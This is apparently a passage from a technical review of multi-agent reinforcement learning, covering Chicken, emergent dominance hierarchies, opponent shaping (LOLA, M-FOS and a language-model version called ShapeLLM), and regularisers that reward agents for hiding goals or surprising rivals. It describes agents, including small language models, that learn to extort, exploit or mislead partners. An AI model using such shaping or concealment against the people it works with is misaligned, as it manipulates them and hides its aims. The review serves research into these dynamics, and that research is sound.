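The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets the best result, but if both go straight, they crash. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, used the following payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell:

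| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 swerves | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Agent 1 goes straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

If agent 2 always goes straight, agent 1 gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so it should swerve. If agent 1 always swerves, agent 2 gets 40 by going straight and only 30 by swerving, so it should go straight. This one-sided outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the same outcome with the roles reversed.

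Hutter's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs, except that each agent gets 10 instead of −30 when both defect. An exploited agent can therefore gain by defecting, just as a dragged agent in COMPROMISE can gain by pulling.

An agent can make its partner yield by going straight only slightly more than a quarter of the time. If agent 2 swerves with probability $q$, agent 1 expects $30q$ from swerving and $40q - 30(1-q) = 70q - 30$ from going straight, so swerving is better for agent 1 whenever $q$ is below 0.75.

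This threshold also explains how two naive learners can end up in opposite roles. If both start by swerving half the time, both at first learn to swerve more. Near 75%, a small difference between them starts to grow. The agent that swerves slightly less gives its partner a reason to swerve more, which in turn raises the first agent's payoff from going straight. Hutter found this split in experiments where the agents could also predict each other's choices before acting. One naive learner learned to go straight every time and the other to swerve every time, and small differences in their initial parameters decided which agent took which role. Their mean payoff was 20, compared with 30 if both had swerved.

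### Dominance hierarchies among naive learners

The same process can produce a ranking in a larger group, as Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their environment, Chicken Coop, six agents pair off at random in every episode and play one round of Chicken. Each agent observes only its opponent's identity number, then plays "hawk" (going straight) or "dove" (swerving). Two doves get 0 each and two hawks get −10 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2.

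Each agent had its own neural network and learned from its own reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents received no reward for rank and did not model what the others were learning.

Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if its share of hawk moves in their meetings was higher by more than 0.55. In the four populations they examined pair by pair, every pair developed such a relationship. They trained 300 populations in all, which produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A, and the rest were strict rankings.

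Chance seems to decide which agent ranks highest. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 rankings drawn at random would include about 245 different ones, close to the number Rachum and colleagues found. Yet once a population settled on a hierarchy, it kept that hierarchy. Higher learning rates made the ranks less stable in preliminary experiments, where agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another.

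The hierarchies depended on the agents' ability to recognise each other, because an agent must tell its opponents apart to yield to some and stand firm against others. When Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a growing share of episodes, the difference in aggressiveness within pairs shrank.

Trained agents could also pass a hierarchy on to untrained ones. The researchers moved some trained agents into a new group, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers in the median group reproduced 80% of the original relationships among the four places they had taken, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

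The experienced agents had learned to play hawk against certain identity numbers. A newcomer with one of these numbers got −10 if it played hawk too and −2 if it yielded, so it learned to yield. The 80% figure covers only pairs of newcomers, so the experienced agents must also have influenced pairs they weren't in. A newcomer that often meets hawks probably learns to yield more generally, including to other newcomers.

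### Shaping the partner's next update

Among naive learners, luck largely determines who wins. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can try to make itself the winner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines this approach, called opponent shaping, as acting to manipulate how another player learns and therefore how it later behaves.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced an early method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, known as LOLA. While a naive learner treats its partner as fixed, a LOLA agent tries to raise the return it would get after the partner's next update. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies and $J_1$ and $J_2$ the expected returns, agent 1's update is

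$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$$

The term $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1$ is the naive learner's update, with step size $\delta$. The rest is the shaping term, which moves agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2's next update more useful to agent 1. In this term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1$ measures how agent 1's return would change if agent 2's policy changed, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} J_2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The factor $\eta$ is the step size that agent 1 assumes for agent 2.

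Applying the formula to Chicken shows how this can train a partner to yield. Suppose that each policy is a single number, the probability of swerving, $p_1$ or $p_2$. With Hutter's payoffs, the sum of the two gradients for agent 1 is

$$(30 - 40p_2) \;-\; 40\,\eta\,(70 - 40p_1)$$

The factor $70 - 40p_1$ is always positive because agent 1 benefits whenever agent 2 swerves more. The factor $-40$ is negative because agent 2 has less reason to swerve when agent 1 swerves more. The shaping term therefore always pushes agent 1 towards going straight. If both agents go straight every time and crash, the naive term is $+30$, which favours swerving, but the shaping term is $-2800\eta$, which outweighs it once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.011. The exact threshold depends on how the policy is parameterised.

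Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two agents play many rounds and can react to what happened in the previous round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners defected almost constantly and averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The LOLA agent gained more, but its partner also did better than with another naive learner.

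LOLA requires the partner's parameters or an estimate of them from its behaviour, and its lookahead covers only one update. The formula also assumes the partner is a naive learner. Roy and colleagues' agents in COMPROMISE had no shaping term, so this mechanism does not explain the domination there.

### Shaping over many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) extended the horizon in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a meta-game, in which each step is a complete episode of the ordinary game. After each episode, the partner updates its policy and the shaper chooses its own policy for the next one.

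In the simple games, the shaper bases this choice on both agents' previous policies, and the meta-game lasts for 100 episodes. The training algorithm updates the shaper's rule for choosing only after the meta-game ends, to raise the shaper's total return over all 100 episodes. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a lower return in early episodes if this changes the partner in a way that raises its own return later. M-FOS also does not need a formula for the partner's update because it learns from the results.

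In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, until the naive learner mostly cooperated. It then switched repeatedly between outright defection and a policy close to extortion. The naive learner's policy swung back and forth because each update moved it only part of the way towards its best response.

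Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that always played the best response to the shaper's next policy. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes the two returns rise and fall together, so its opponent gains by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had not expected a learning algorithm to find such a strategy without prior knowledge of it.

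In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, an agent that goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, the one that swerves gets −1, and each gets −100 in a crash. M-FOS averaged 0.97 and its naive partner −1.03, so the partner yielded almost every time. LOLA did nearly as well, averaging 0.94 to its partner's −0.97. M-FOS's longer horizon added little in Chicken, where yielding is stable once the partner has learned it. It mattered more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the shaper had to keep renewing the partner's cooperation.

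M-FOS also exploited a naive learner in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Two naive learners playing each other averaged 4.25 points each. Against M-FOS, the naive learner scored −24.62 and M-FOS scored 44.26.

The review *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this result as guiding the naive learner towards socially optimal cooperation. The naive learner learned to take more coins of its own colour, which is the cooperative behaviour, and the total return rose from 8.5 to 19.64. But the shaper's return rose by more than the total did, so the naive learner's return fell. Two M-FOS agents trained together earned 20.56 each, and their combined return was more than twice 19.64.

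### When both agents are shapers

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two shapers usually cooperate. Two LOLA agents received an average reward of −1.04 each, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating. Foerster and colleagues classed 81.0% of the outcomes as tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. If an agent answers defection with defection, its partner's best plan is to cooperate, and both LOLA agents learn to create this incentive.

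Two M-FOS agents scored −1.01 against each other. Lu and colleagues first trained them mostly against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because starting with two M-FOS agents gave unstable results that depended on the initial policies.

In Chicken, by contrast, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they crashed most of the time. Each went straight to make the other swerve, and neither swerved. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because a LOLA agent assumes that it can shape a naive opponent and does not have to adapt to being shaped itself. This assumption is wrong when the other agent also uses LOLA.

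Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in Chicken, so they avoided crashes. One could still have dominated the other, since an agent that always wins gets 1 and its yielding partner gets −1, for an average of 0.

When M-FOS played LOLA, the M-FOS agent yielded, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. The agent that commits first has a large advantage in this game. LOLA typically goes straight with high probability after a single update, while M-FOS had to begin with a random policy. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

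A developer might try to gain an advantage by giving an agent a larger $\eta$, so that it anticipates larger learning steps by its partner. Hutter tested this with pairs of LOLA agents whose actual learning rate was 1. The table gives the average final payoff in Chicken for the agent with the $\eta$ in the left-hand column:

| Agent's $\eta$ | Partner's $\eta$ = 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
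| 1 | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

An agent with $\eta = 3$ earned 33.00 against an agent with $\eta = 1$, which earned only 9.80. But agents with $\eta$ set to 10 or 30 earned almost nothing against agents with 1 or 3. Hutter's explanation is that the partner's current gradient poorly predicts where the partner will be after a very large step. If both developers choose 3, their agents average 21.17 each, hardly more than the 20 that two naive learners get.

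In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising $\eta$ to 3 brought no advantage. An agent with $\eta = 3$ averaged 29.37 and its partner with $\eta = 1$ averaged 29.55, both close to the 30 that mutual cooperation gives. The results in Chicken also depended on how the update was calculated. These figures come from a version that calculates the partner's step exactly. With a first-order approximation, close to the formula given earlier, and a large $\eta$, both agents went straight and got the worst possible payoff.

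### Shaping between language models

Language models can also learn to shape each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both agents in every pair were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each model received a description of the game and the result of the last round, then output its move as a single token, such as "C" or "D".

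Each training trial consisted of five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The naive learner updated its parameters with PPO after every episode to raise its return in that episode. The shaper updated only at the end of a trial, to raise its return over all five episodes. Its prompt also included a running count of each combination of moves in the trial, from which it could infer how its partner was changing. The baseline was a pair of naive learners. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

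Three of the games tested exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. In Chicken, each agent got 2 if both swerved and lost 5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 3. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, one agent won a point from the other if their choices matched and lost a point if they differed.

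The cooperative tests used two more games, Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, two agents that both hunt a stag get 4 each, and two that both hunt hares get 1 each. If only one hunts a hare, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and its partner's payoffs are unchanged.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive partner |
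|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, naive learners earned equal returns only when averaged over runs. In each run, the pair settled into one of the two one-sided equilibria, where one agent earned about 3 and the other about 1. The gap was still about 2 with a shaper present, but the shaper always won. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, which led to this result.

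In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper also began by reducing its cooperation. It then held steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally cut its own cooperation to almost nothing. By the end, the partner was earning 0.10 per round and could have earned about 1 by defecting, so unlike in Chicken, it was not playing a best response. The evaluation took place after training had ended and doesn't show how long the partner would have kept cooperating.

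The shaper's extra information did not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of earlier moves in the current episode, the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies hardly changed. In Chicken, the better-informed agent earned 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but the models had initially tended towards that outcome. Changing the labels for the partner's moves reversed the initial tendency, and the better-informed agent then earned 1.00 to its partner's 3.00. A shaper facing a partner with these labels still earned close to 3.

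Shapers also succeeded against partners that began by choosing the first action (cooperating, playing heads or swerving) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers earned an average of 3.97 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.98 in Matching Pennies and 2.98 in Chicken. Partners that were more cooperative at the start earned less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, though the differences were small.

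All these results come from one small model, games with two moves, and agents that could not talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that negotiation in natural language might strengthen or weaken shaping. Their experiments show that language models can train a partner to yield through play alone, but they don't show how often larger models would do so in practical tasks.

### What decides between exploitation and cooperation

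A shaper maximises its own return, so what it teaches its partner depends on which of the partner's behaviours gives the shaper the highest return. In Stag Hunt, the shaper gets its highest payoff only if both agents hunt the stag, and the partner then gets the same payoff. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both agents hunting hares, because a hare is the safer choice for an agent that cannot count on its partner. With a shaper, every run ended with both agents hunting the stag.

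The two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma allow a more direct comparison, since the naive partner had the same payoffs in both. In the standard version, the shaper could get 4 by exploiting its partner and 3 from mutual cooperation, and the partner ended with 0.10. When the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation rose to 6, the partner ended with 2.86. A shaper's influence can help its partner when the shaper's reward favours cooperation.

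Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. The shaper would then always cooperate, but its partner would still be rewarded only for its own payoff and would gain by defecting. The equilibrium therefore favoured the partner.

Whether an agent learns to exploit its partner also depends on how the partner can respond. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, while two M-FOS agents that shape each other learn to reciprocate. A shaper has no reason to expect a lasting loss of reward from exploiting a naive learner, but another shaper can reduce the reward from exploitation by responding to defection with defection.

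Retaliation supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent can punish defection without hurting itself. With Hutter's payoffs, an agent that answers defection with defection gets 10 instead of 0. In Chicken, punishment also hurts the punisher, since an agent that answers going straight with going straight gets −30 instead of 0. This makes it harder for two shapers to reach a fair outcome, and if neither yields, both can end up worse off than a naive learner that does.

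## Reversing or replacing the predictability term

If a predictability term leads one agent to dominate the other, the simplest remedy is to drop the term whenever the agents have separate rewards. Dropping it did not lower mean return on COMPROMISE, where Roy and colleagues measured 18.1 for plain MADDPG and 8.8 for TeamReg, which adds the term. They also tested a version of TeamReg whose agents still learned to predict each other but were not rewarded for being predictable ($\lambda_2 = 0$). Its mean was 12.9, still below plain MADDPG, possibly because the same network chooses an agent's actions and predicts its partner's, so training on the predictions also alters the agent's own behaviour. The versions also used different learning rates, which may account for some of the difference.

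A reward for predictability can make an agent less active even without a rival. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent has to cross a maze and does best when an observer can guess its next action. The task needs a small penalty because, without it, the agent could stay in one place by repeating an action the observer expected. COMPROMISE has no such penalty.

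In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023), Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues trained a single car on a simulated highway and penalised it for hard-to-predict movements. With a medium penalty weight, the car's average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.06 and it stopped overtaking. It earned less reward per step, but its total reward rose from 18.88 to 21.03 because episodes lasted longer. Such caution may suit a crowded road, but a partner that is also learning could exploit it. The paper does not claim that predictability is always desirable.

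Without the predictability term, though, agents again depend on reaching a landmark by chance. An experimenter who wants to keep an extra signal could reverse the term, so that it rewards an agent for being hard to predict, or replace it with a reward for synchronised behaviour.

### Hiding a goal from a rival

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used the same term for friends and rivals and changed only its sign. In their tasks, one agent knows which of two places is the goal in the current episode. A second agent, the observer, has to work this out by watching the first. The informed agent maximises

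$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A;G\mid S)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's own reward, and $I(A;G\mid S)$ is how much its action $A$ reveals about the goal $G$ to an observer that knows the state $S$. A positive $\beta$ rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative $\beta$ for hiding it.

The calculation compares the agent's policy for the current goal, $\pi_g$, with its average policy over all goals, $\pi_0$:

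$$I(A;G\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi_g(a\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_g(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. An agent that always steps towards it reveals 1 bit with its first step, which is enough to identify the goal's side. An agent that steps towards it 75% of the time and away from it otherwise reveals about 0.19 bits. One that goes straight up in both cases reveals nothing. The training algorithm adds $\beta$ times the number of bits revealed to the reward at every step, so the agent also learns to seek out states where its later actions will reveal more if $\beta$ is positive, or less if it is negative.

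The informed agent trains alone and needs no model of the observer. The experimenter only has to know in advance whether the observer will be a friend or a rival. If the actions carry no information about the goal, no observer can use them to guess it better than chance. But an observer's failure to guess the goal doesn't prove that the actions carry no information, because an observer with limited abilities may miss it.

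In the first task, the two possible goals were in the top corners of a five-by-five grid. Agents with a negative $\beta$ went straight up for as long as they could before turning, which hid the goal without lengthening their route. Strouse and colleagues then froze these policies and trained observers to reach the same goal. The observers took about 30% longer when the informed agent hid the goal than when it shared it. When the informed agent had no information term, the observers' times were between these two, but closer to the times with sharing. The researchers reported only the best of ten observers for each informed agent, so the delay does not simply reflect poor learning by the observers.

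In the second task, a key-and-door game, the informed agent could pick up a key that fitted only one door, or hide its goal by taking a longer route past a master key that opened both. The observer had a shorter path to the doors and could win if it found out early which one was right. The observer won or tied in about 100% of episodes when the informed agent shared the goal or had no information term. With a negative $\beta$, the informed agent learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and the observer then won or tied much less than half the time. The method can therefore train an agent to give up some reward to hide its goal, but it did not do so reliably even in this small game.

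Hiding a goal would help little in COMPROMISE, where each agent can already see both landmarks. Roy and colleagues point out that the method applies only to tasks with an explicit goal. If an experimenter treated the position of an agent's landmark as the goal, a negative $\beta$ might encourage domination, because an agent reveals least about its landmark when its actions do not depend on where the landmark is, which is how a passive agent behaves. A positive $\beta$ would discourage passivity, since the agent would have to move differently for different landmark positions, though not necessarily towards them.

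An agent can be predictable without revealing its goal. Robotics researchers use the word legibility for how clearly behaviour reveals a goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) defines it as the probability that a person who has watched part of an agent's path will correctly identify its goal. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) encourages legibility by penalising actions that would also be likely under the agent's other policies. In its tests, an agent whose task was to walk over cells of one colour made wider detours around the other colours as the penalty grew. Such a penalty would apply to a passive agent in COMPROMISE, because the agent behaves much the same wherever its landmark is.

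A term that misleads a rival may also reduce an agent's own reward too much. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) designed three terms to mislead an adversary that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One leads the adversary to any false conclusion, another to a particular false conclusion, and the third to the belief that a false reward explains the behaviour as well as the real one. For each term, they derived a limit on how much reward the agent can lose, but TeamReg has no such limit.

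### Rewarding an agent for surprising its rivals

A closer counterpart to reversing TeamReg is to reward an agent when a rival's expectations turn out to be wrong. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, trained agents either to match the expectations of their teammates or to violate those of their adversaries. Each agent learns a model $f$ that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. For adversaries, the extra reward is the model's average error:

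$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_{\text{adv}}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_{\text{adv}}}\big\|\,o'_k - f(o_k, a)\,\big\|$$

The sum runs over the adversaries in view, $a$ is the agent's action, and $o_k$ and $o'_k$ are the parts of its current and next observations that adversary $k$ can also see. For teammates, the same error is a penalty for the agent. An agent has no access to the others' models, so it uses its own instead.

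Ma and colleagues tested this on three contests between teams. In keep-away, the agents try to occupy a landmark while adversaries that do not know which landmark it is push them away. In predator-prey, the agents try to escape their adversaries. In physical deception, the agents earn reward for occupying a goal and lose reward if an adversary works out where it is and gets there. The table gives mean returns and standard errors over five training runs. The last column shows the better of two variants, which reward an agent for being predictable either to its own model or to its teammates.

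| Task (agents against adversaries) | Task reward only | Surprising adversaries | Best predictable variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away (2 v 2) | 4.58 ± 3.27 | 19.46 ± 5.05 | 12.84 ± 4.29 |
| Predator-prey (2 v 2) | −4.72 ± 2.4 | −2.51 ± 1.70 | −7.58 ± 2.55 |
| Physical deception (2 v 1) | 93.60 ± 8.61 | 92.20 ± 4.23 | 101.72 ± 6.31 |
| Keep-away (4 v 4) | 0.75 ± 1.82 | 11.29 ± 9.02 | 9.83 ± 11.22 |
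| Predator-prey (4 v 4) | −28.75 ± 7.3 | −21.37 ± 7.02 | −9.14 ± 5.57 |
| Physical deception (4 v 2) | 166.89 ± 27.72 | 182.61 ± 17.63 | 186.83 ± 21.92 |

Only the result for keep-away with two agents a side is fairly clear, with a gain of about 2.5 times its standard error. The gain in the smaller predator-prey task is less than one standard error. With four agents a side, the agents that were predictable to themselves did best in predator-prey. The reward for surprise brought no clear benefit in physical deception, the task in which hiding the goal matters most.

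Some of the gain in keep-away may come from better exploration rather than from confusing the adversaries. The model takes the agent's action as an input, so the reward depends on how surprising the action's consequences are, not on how surprising the choice of action was. The reward also closely resembles a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for visiting situations that its own model predicts badly. Ma and colleagues tested a curiosity reward too, and it raised the return in keep-away to 11.88 ± 2.88.

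Reversing the sign in TeamReg itself would have a different effect, because its term compares an agent's action with the one its partner predicted. The agent could earn reward by doing the opposite of what its partner expected, even if that took it away from its own landmark. As the partner's predictions improved, the agent would have to keep changing its behaviour. Roy and colleagues tried only positive weights, between 0.001 and 1, so they did not test whether such an agent would avoid being dragged.

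An agent may not need a separate term to learn concealment when its interests are strictly opposed to its rival's. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) models an attacker that plans a route while a defender tries to infer how the attacker represents the terrain and places barriers accordingly. In simulations, concealment emerged because it improved the attacker's performance. A rival can also do well without acting at random, since it can be certain of its next move while its opponents are not. In one episode of a game of tag in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the prey's estimated value roughly followed how certain it was about which action to take.

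### Synchronising behaviour with a coach

Roy and colleagues also developed CoachReg, which trains agents to recognise the same situation at the same time and switch behaviour together, instead of rewarding predictable actions.

Each agent has a policy network whose first hidden layer contains 128 units. Each of four masks keeps a different set of 32 units and switches off the rest, so the network contains four sub-policies that can respond differently to the same observation. At every step, the agent chooses a mask based on its own observation.

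Left to themselves, two agents might switch masks at different times. During training, a further network, the coach, sees both agents' observations and proposes one mask for both. Each agent then maximises an objective with three parts:

$$J_i \;-\; c_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{coach}}\,\|\,p_i\big) \;+\; c_2\, J_i^{\text{coach}}$$

The first part, $J_i$, is the agent's return with the mask it chose. The second penalises the agent if its probabilities for the four masks, $p_i$, differ from the coach's, $p^{\text{coach}}$, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The third is the agent's return with the coach's mask. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how much the second and third parts count. The coach learns to propose masks that bring high returns and that the agents can match from what they see. The researchers remove the coach after training, and the agents choose their masks alone.

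On COMPROMISE, CoachReg had by far the highest mean return. The errors are standard errors over ten training runs.

| Method | Mean return | Return gap reported |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 19.1 ± 1.2 | Yes |
| MADDPG | 18.1 ± 1.1 | Yes |
| MADDPG, both agents using one network | 19.6 ± 1.5 | Yes |
| MADDPG with prediction only | 12.9 ± 0.9 | No |
| TeamReg | 8.8 ± 0.9 | Yes |
| MADDPG with masks but no coach | 18.4 ± 1.3 | No |
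| CoachReg | 31.1 ± 1.1 | No |

Agents with masks but no coach did no better than plain MADDPG, so the masks alone do not explain the improvement. The coach synchronises the agents, but it is also trained to maximise their mean return, which rises if a choice lowers one agent's return by 5 points and raises the other's by 20. CoachReg therefore brings a shared objective into training even though the agents' rewards are separate. No version in the comparison had a coach that synchronised the agents without also maximising their mean return, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of synchronisation from that of the shared objective.

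Results on other tasks suggest synchronisation does matter. CoachReg also had the highest mean when two linked agents bounced a ball towards a target, and in a football task it was the only one of the four methods tested that reliably learned to score. The agents in both tasks already shared their rewards, so the coach's shared objective added nothing new. In a task where two predators chase a prey, the agents often settled on a single mask, and CoachReg had no clear advantage.

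Roy and colleagues did not report the return gap for CoachReg, so the higher mean does not show that the agents shared the reward equally. For total domination, one agent would have to collect about 62 points per episode, or reach a landmark every 16 steps. If a direct trip to an agent's own landmark takes longer than that on average, the result rules out total domination, but not a moderate imbalance. Synchronisation does not prevent domination either, since two agents could use the same mask throughout while one dragged the other. The coach's objective discourages dragging only insofar as it lowers the mean.

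### When the other agent is both rival and partner

Strouse and colleagues assume the other agent is known to be either a friend or a foe, and ELIGN's adversaries are opponents for the whole game. In COMPROMISE, the same agent is both a partner and a rival. When the two landmarks lie in the same direction, both agents gain if each knows where the other will pull, but when the landmarks lie in opposite directions, an agent that predictably gives way loses its turn.

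Switching the sign between these situations would not fully solve the problem, because both fair and unfair behaviour can produce a low prediction error. An agent that always heads for the closer landmark is easy to predict, since its partner can see both landmarks, but so is an agent that never resists. The term would reward both agents if positive and penalise both if negative. Passivity is also the easier of the two behaviours to learn early in training, before an agent has found any reward.

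Another approach lets the agent's own return determine how much it reveals. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, studied games in which the players' interests need not be identical or opposed. Their agent demonstrates its intent to an uncertain partner but stops when a better-informed partner would not improve the agent's performance. This avoids fixing the sign of the predictability term, but it does not protect the partner, because the agent still aims to maximize its own return.

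In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a sender advises a receiver that collects objects, and the two value the objects differently. The more their interests differed, the less often the sender recommended what was best for the receiver. When the receiver could see little for itself, the sender typically recommended only actions that served the sender's own interests. The advice improved when the receiver had better observations. A sender that learns from separate rewards may therefore be most exploitative towards a partner with few alternatives.

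It can be hard to inform a partner without helping a rival, even when they are different agents. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested language models on the Chameleon Game, in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others must identify the chameleon without giving the word away. In four-player games with 16 possible words, GPT-5 players won 0% of games against a GPT-5 chameleon, though they could have won 23% by ignoring the secret. Telling models to conceal more barely helped, but changing their internal activations directly did help. In COMPROMISE, an agent has only one partner, so it cannot try to inform one and mislead another.

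A predictability term that works at one degree of shared interest may fail at another. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of mixed-motive test environments, argues that researchers should vary how much agents benefit from each other's rewards, because a ranking of algorithms under one reward setting need not hold under others. No published experiment seems to do this for a predictability term, with both positive and negative weights and a separate return for each agent.

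## Keeping the losing agent learning

Dropping or replacing the predictability term changes what the agents are trained for. Other remedies keep both goals and change how the agents are trained, so that an agent that has fallen behind can still catch up. Most come from research on contests, where the loser is trying to win but lacks the skill. A passive agent in COMPROMISE may not be trying at all, so a remedy that works in a contest may not help it.

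### How an agent gets locked into losing

Many learning algorithms, including PPO, update a policy in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

The advantage, $A_t$, is how much better things went after an action than the agent expected. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An agent that wins some games and loses others can learn from the difference. But an agent that loses every game comes to expect the loss, so its advantages and updates shrink towards zero.

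A penalty for losing does not keep a losing agent learning, because an agent that gets −1000 whatever it does learns as little as one that always gets zero. Discounting makes a late loss count less than an early one, so the agent learns to hold out longer, but that may not bring it closer to winning.

The stronger agent learns which of its actions the weaker one cannot counter and uses them more, so the weaker agent becomes less likely to win by accident. In a contest with a fixed prize, once the stronger agent always wins, neither agent's returns vary, so both may stop improving. In COMPROMISE, the dominant agent can still raise its return by dragging its partner to each new landmark faster.

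A dragged agent in COMPROMISE receives some reward, because its partner sometimes pulls it over its own landmark. But it gets these 10 points whatever force it was exerting, so its critic learns little about which forces would earn more. Random pushes may eventually reveal the connection between force and reward, which could be why some of the passive agents trained by Roy and colleagues later began to pull.

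### Training against older opponents

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, encountered this lock-in when they trained four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 powered joints to compete in a three-dimensional physics simulator. In one task, Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to be first to reach the goal behind the other. In another, Sumo, each tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. The winner gets 1000 and the loser −1000, and if nobody wins, both get −1000.

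When two ants learned Run to Goal by always playing the latest version of each other, one became more skilled early on and the other could not recover. Bansal and colleagues then had each agent play randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, and training became more stable.

Older versions of the opponent help because the losing agent can still beat some of them, so its results vary again. Suppose it can beat only versions from the first 200 rounds of training. If it samples evenly from the opponent's whole history, it meets a beatable version in one game in five after 1,000 rounds, but in only one in 20 after 4,000. If it samples only from the most recent half of the history, it meets no beatable version after round 400.

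To find out how far back to sample, Bansal and colleagues trained four agents on Sumo with different limits and had them play each other. The table gives the average percentages of games won and lost; the rest were draws.

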